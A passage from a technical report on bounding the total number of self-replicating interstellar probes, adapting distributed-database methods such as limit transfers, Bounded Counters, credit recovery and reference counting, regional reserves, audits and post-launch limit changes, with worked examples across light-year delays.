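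An upper limit works in the same way. If two sites may use at most 100 units between them, one can have a limit of 40 and the other a limit of 60. A site can always lower its own limit safely, but it may raise it only after the other site has made room. A transfer therefore takes five steps:

1. The site that needs more sends a request.
2. The other site decides how much to give. It may refuse, and it can't give units that it has already used.
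3. The giver lowers its own limit and stores the new value permanently.
4. The giver sends a message stating the amount.
5. The receiver raises its limit by that amount.

Every increase follows an equal decrease somewhere else, so the limits never add up to more than they did at the start. If the message in step 4 is late or lost, the decrease has happened but the matching increase hasn't, so some capacity goes unused.

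Suppose N is 100,000 and two regions, at rest relative to each other, are 1,000 light-years apart. Region A has a limit of 60,000 and has allocated 30,000. Region B has a limit of 40,000, has allocated almost all of it, and requests 15,000 more (own arithmetic).

| Year | Event | A's limit | B's limit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B sends its request | 60,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | A lowers its limit and replies | 45,000 | 40,000 | 85,000 |
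| 2,000 | B raises its limit | 45,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |

If B raised its limit when it sent the request, the two limits would add up to 115,000 for the 1,000 years the request took to reach A. During that time A might deal out its full 60,000, so the total could reach 115,000.

If the reply gets lost, the sum stays at 85,000 until A resends it. A can't take the units back after a long silence, because B may have received them. Zhu and Wang give each transfer a single record that can change only once, from pending to either accepted or cancelled. If B keeps this record, B can accept the units as soon as they arrive. To cancel, A would have to ask B and wait at least 2,000 years for confirmation.

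B should therefore ask well before it runs out. If B's population doubles every 500 years, it grows sixteenfold during the 2,000-year wait, so B must ask by the time it has used a sixteenth of its limit. If B is instead a sphere 300 light-years in radius whose front advances at 0.017c, it can wait until just over a quarter of its limit is left (own arithmetic).

Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina used formulas, not a test, to compare their protocol with two-phase commit, a standard method in which both sites lock their records until they agree on a change. With a message delay of 100 milliseconds and short transactions, their protocol would handle 563 transactions per second when the limits left enough room, against 308 for two-phase commit. When a site had to ask for more room first, a transaction would take 228 milliseconds instead of 340.

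At 1,000 light-years, message delay would outweigh everything else. By the same formulas, a site that needs more room would wait about 2,000 years, compared with 3,000 under two-phase commit. A site with enough room gains more, because it doesn't wait at all, while two-phase commit would still take 2,000 years (own arithmetic).

Because each message states an amount to add rather than a new limit, transfers can arrive in any order. An earlier protocol by Carvalho and Roucairol sent the limits themselves, and a site had to wait for acknowledgements before its next change could take effect. Over 1,000 light-years, that would allow one change every 2,000 years. But if A repeats a message that states an amount, B might add the same 15,000 twice.

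### The Bounded Counter

Numbering the transfers, as described earlier, would prevent this error. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) avoids it with different bookkeeping. Its Bounded Counter is the shared counter described earlier, which several computers can lower without contacting one another. In the paper's example, the counter starts at 40 and must not fall below 10, so there are 30 rights to subtract 1. The first computer starts with all 30 and gives 10 to each of the other two. The second computer later adds 1 to the counter, which creates one more right.

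| Computer | Rights created | Sent | Received | Used | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The counter's value is now 30, which is 20 above the minimum and so matches the 20 rights left. For probes, a right would be a unit of budget, and "used" would be the number of probes built.

All three computers store a copy of the whole table, including how many rights each computer has sent to each of the others. Each computer is the only one that changes the entries for the rights it has created, sent and used. These numbers never fall, so if two copies of the table disagree about an entry, the larger number is newer. A computer that receives another's table therefore keeps the larger number for each entry, and old or repeated reports change nothing.

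In the transfer, region A would report that it has given region B 15,000 units in total, instead of telling B to add 15,000. B could receive this report ten times and still have only 15,000 extra units. If the report got lost, B could still get the total from any later report by A, or from a third region that passed it on.

Repeated requests are harmless for a similar reason. Each request includes the total the sender has received from the giver so far, and the giver ignores the request if it has already sent more than that.

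A computer with an out-of-date table can't use more rights than it has either. Its record can only be missing incoming rights, just as the record of a payment account with a single owner can only be missing incoming payments.

The proof by Balegas and colleagues relies on three assumptions. Each computer must carry out its operations one at a time, because two simultaneous operations could use the same right. The database must merge conflicting versions of the table without discarding any changes. A computer that crashes must either stay down or restart with its permanent memory intact. Balegas and colleagues also wrote a formal specification of the counter, and a checking program found no violation in the cases it generated.

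A probe that restored an old backup would break the third assumption. Reports from its neighbours could correct its record, but only if those neighbours had received the newer numbers before the failure.

Balegas and colleagues also suggest that if a data centre fails permanently, the others can recover its rights, because their tables show how many it had. Reissuing rights this way would be unsafe for distant probes, because a region might have built more copies after its last report.

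The table has about n² entries for n computers. A million probes would need about a trillion entries, but 100 regional reserves would need about 10,000 (own arithmetic). The counter therefore suits reserves better than individual probes, which can keep using plain budgets.

### Tests in three data centres

Balegas and colleagues tested the counter on the Riak database, using two data centres in America and one in Europe. Messages between the centres took about 80 to 160 milliseconds. They compared the counter with two other systems. In the weak system, each data centre had its own copy of an ordinary counter, and a client subtracted from the local copy if its value was still high enough. In the strong system, all clients used one counter in a single data centre. The table shows the median wait under light load and the result of a separate test of the limit.

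| System | Median wait | Limit exceeded? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 ms | Yes |
| Strong | 5 ms for local clients, about 170 ms for remote ones | No |
| Bounded Counter | 4 to 8 ms | No |

To test the limit, the researchers started the counter at 6,000 and varied the number of clients subtracting from it. With the weak system, the excess grew with the number of clients, because several could read the same value before any of them subtracted.

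In another test, five clients used up all 6,000 units of a Bounded Counter. Most operations were fast, but a few took much longer because a data centre had run out of rights and had to get more from another. This happened most often near the end of the test.

These delays were rare because the data centres shared rights in advance. A centre with few rights asked one with more for half the difference between them, and no centre gave away more than half of what it had. Regions of probes would need advance sharing even more, since requesting and receiving budget from 1,000 light-years away takes at least 2,000 years.

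Under heavy load, the Bounded Counter handled more operations than the weak system, but only because it saved many changes to storage at once. When the researchers turned this feature off, it handled far fewer. They didn't test a failed data centre or a broken connection, so their claim that separated data centres can keep using their own rights follows from the design rather than from a test.

Later projects have used the same idea. Shapiro and colleagues include a Bounded Counter in Antidote, an open-source database that can run on servers worldwide, according to the project's page, AntidoteDB. Their example is a health system's budget, where a purchase needs no outside approval as long as the local share covers it. SyncFree's *Bounded Counters* describes a standalone version. Programmers using it must make sure that operations run in sequence and decide when to transfer rights.

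### Reusing a dead probe's place

Sridhar and colleagues, who use bounded counters for payments, point out that the same method can limit the size of a set that gains and loses members. A limit on the number of live probes would work this way, with each probe's unit becoming available again when the probe dies.

Two methods from computing show how to return such credit. *Global Quiescence Detection Based on Credit Distribution and Recovery* (Mattern, 1989) uses credit to detect when a computation spread over many machines has finished. A controller starts with a credit of 1. Whenever a machine gives work to another, it sends part of its credit along, and a machine that finishes returns its credit to the controller. Once the controller has the full credit again, no machine is still working and no work is in transit. If probes returned all N units of credit this way, their makers would know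 that no probes were left.

The other method, weighted reference counting, determines when a computer may delete an object that other machines might still use. Suppose the object has a weight of 64, and the first reference to it carries all 64. A machine that copies the reference splits the weight into 32 and 32 without sending a message. Bevan (1987) explains in *Distributed garbage collection using reference counting* that a machine needs to send a message only when it deletes its reference, to return that reference's weight to the object's owner. When all 64 have come back, the owner can delete the object.

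If a returned weight gets lost, the object only stays in memory longer than necessary. But if the owner counts a returned weight of 32 twice, its total reaches 64 and it deletes an object that another machine is still using. Similarly, if a reserve counted a dead probe's unit twice, two new probes could replace that one probe.

*Distributed Garbage Collection for Network Objects* (Birrell and Wobber) describes a collector that keeps a list of the machines that hold references instead of a count. Removing a name a second time has no effect. A probe reserve could likewise record each dead probe's serial number and accept its credit only once.

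It must also be certain that the probe is dead. A probe that retires as planned can permanently disable itself and use a separate transmitter to return its credit, but one that just falls silent might restart later. In *On Detecting Termination in the Crash-Recovery Model*, Freiling, Majuntke and Mittal prove that machines can't reliably detect the end of a computation if crashed machines may recover. Their earlier report, *Termination Detection in an Asynchronous Distributed System with Crash-Recovery Failures* (2006), explains that reliable detection would require a failure detector that can predict the future.

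They also study a weaker version of the problem that allows a finite number of mistakes. With a limit on live probes, each mistake could add one probe beyond the limit, so a dead probe's place should become free only after another probe has inspected the wreck.

Some wrecks will never be found, and a place under the live limit is lost if its probe's death can't be confirmed. Suppose the limit is 1,000, each probe lasts a million years, and 1% of deaths are never confirmed. Each place then serves 100 probes on average before it is lost, for a cumulative total of about 100,000. After 100 million years, about 370 of the 1,000 places are still usable (own arithmetic, assuming that probes fill every free place immediately).

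Credit also makes the live limit independent of the observer. Each unit of credit is in only one place at a time and never travels faster than light, so no observer's "now" can include it twice. Observers may disagree about how many probes are working at a given moment, but none can find more than N.

### One reserve or many

Under a total copy limit, the makers must also decide how much budget to hold in reserve and where. Suppose N is 1 million and the probes will settle a disc 25,000 light-years in radius. The makers divide it into 100 equal regions, each about 2,500 light-years in radius. Half of the regions have room for 4,000 probes and half for 16,000, but nobody knows which is which before launch. The table compares three plans. The figures are this report's own arithmetic, and the first two columns of results assume that no budget is lost.

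| Plan | Longest wait for more budget | Final total | Most budget that one failure can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full division at launch, 10,000 per region | No more available | 700,000 | 10,000 |
| One central reserve | 50,000 years | 1 million | Almost 1 million |
| Regional reserves of 10,000, with transfers | 5,000 years within a region, 100,000 between regions | 1 million | 10,000, or more after transfers |

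Full division needs no messages, but it leaves 300,000 units unused in the small regions. To ensure no region runs short, the makers would have to give each one 16,000 units, or 1.6 million in total, which is above the limit. Zhu and Wang describe the same problem with fixed budgets for AI agents.

A central reserve leaves no budget stranded, but requests to it are slow. If it grants 1,000 units at a time, a region at the edge of the disc that wants 16,000 has to send 16 requests, which would take 800,000 years if it waited for each grant before sending the next (own arithmetic). The region could save most of this time by asking early or for larger amounts. The more serious problem is that a single failure could destroy nearly all the remaining budget.

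Regional reserves avoid most of the waiting and limit the damage from one failure. Transfers between regions are slow, but the delay affects only a region's leftover budget.

The makers could also give each region 8,000 units and keep 200,000 at the centre. Most copies would then need no long-distance request, and losing the central reserve would remove at most a fifth of N. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina describe a similar arrangement for employee numbers, in which two company sites each start with 1,000 numbers and get another 1,000 from a master site when they run out. They add that with three or more sites, it may be easier to let one site decide how to distribute spare capacity. The centre could likewise decide how regions share their budgets, while each region still lowered its own limit before sending any budget to another.

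A committee of machines around one star, like the one described earlier, could maintain each reserve, so the reserve would survive the failure of one machine.

### What audits can add

Regular reports let an auditor check whether each region has stayed within its limit. The number of probes a region has built must not exceed its launch budget plus transfers from other regions, minus what it has sent away. A region that has received 10,000 units in total, sent none away and built 10,400 probes is 400 probes over its limit.

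Delayed reports can cause false alarms. Suppose region A sends region B 15,000 units and B uses them at once. If B's report reaches the auditor before A's, B seems to have exceeded its budget. Each region should therefore send its whole table, including the latest numbers it has received from the other regions. B's report would then show the transfer from A.

Zhu and Wang's auditor can read the records but not change them, and it is separate from the programs that enforce the budget, so a faulty auditor can't create budget. For probes, the auditor could send its findings to the reserves, which would decide whether to withhold future grants.

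The centre can sometimes make up for an excess by withholding unused budget. If a region has built 400 probes too many and the centre still has 200,000 units, it can permanently retire 400 of those units. The final total then stays within N, although the extra probes still exist. This works only if the excess has stopped growing. If the extra probes and their offspring double every 500 years, 400 become 12,800 by the time the news has travelled 2,500 light-years (own arithmetic, assuming enough room and material).

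An audit also can't find copies that nobody reports. Neighbouring probes could compare a region's reports with their own observations, though these would also be out of date.

Withholding budget on suspicion alone is safe, unlike reissuing a silent probe's share. If the suspicion is wrong, the probes build fewer copies than they could have.

### Changing the limit after launch

The makers may want a lower limit later, for example because the probes have found life that further copies could harm. In a counting scheme, the centre can easily lower the limit by reducing the count at which it sends the stop order, or by sending the order at once. With the slow front from the earlier example, the final total in a disc would be about 7 percent above the count at which the centre sent the order. The makers can't lower the limit if they divide the whole budget at launch and the probes accept no further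 instructions.

With reserves, they can lower it partway. In another example from Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, a company has set a project's budget at 20 and allowed the project site to spend up to 10. Headquarters can cut the budget to 10 at once. To cut it further, headquarters must first get the project site to lower its spending limit.

If the makers have given 800,000 of 1 million units to the regions, they can destroy the 200,000 in the central reserve and lower N to 800,000 immediately. To lower it to 700,000, they need the regions to give up 100,000 of theirs. The makers can't be certain of the new limit until the regions confirm this, and a round trip from the centre can take up to 50,000 years. If the regions have already built more than 700,000 probes, no order can achieve that limit.

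The makers could also have every probe obey both its budget and any valid stop order. If the order never arrived, the original N would still be a hard bound. The lower limit set by the order would be only as reliable as in a counting scheme, but the makers would lose nothing by trying to impose it.

The limit may depend on what the probes find. Suppose the makers allow one probe for every ten planetary systems the survey finds. A region that finds 500 systems can create 50 units itself, as long as no other region counts the same systems. Adding to a Bounded Counter creates new rights in the same way. But if the makers want to weigh results from the whole galaxy before setting the limit, they have to wait for the reports.

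Raising the limit takes more care than lowering it. If the makers broadcast that N had risen by 200,000, each of the 100 regions might add 200,000 to its own limit, which would allow 20 million more copies (own arithmetic). The makers should issue the 200,000 new units in one place and send them to named regions under the existing transfer rules. They can send an order to stop building to every probe at once, because receiving it twice has the same effect as receiving it once.
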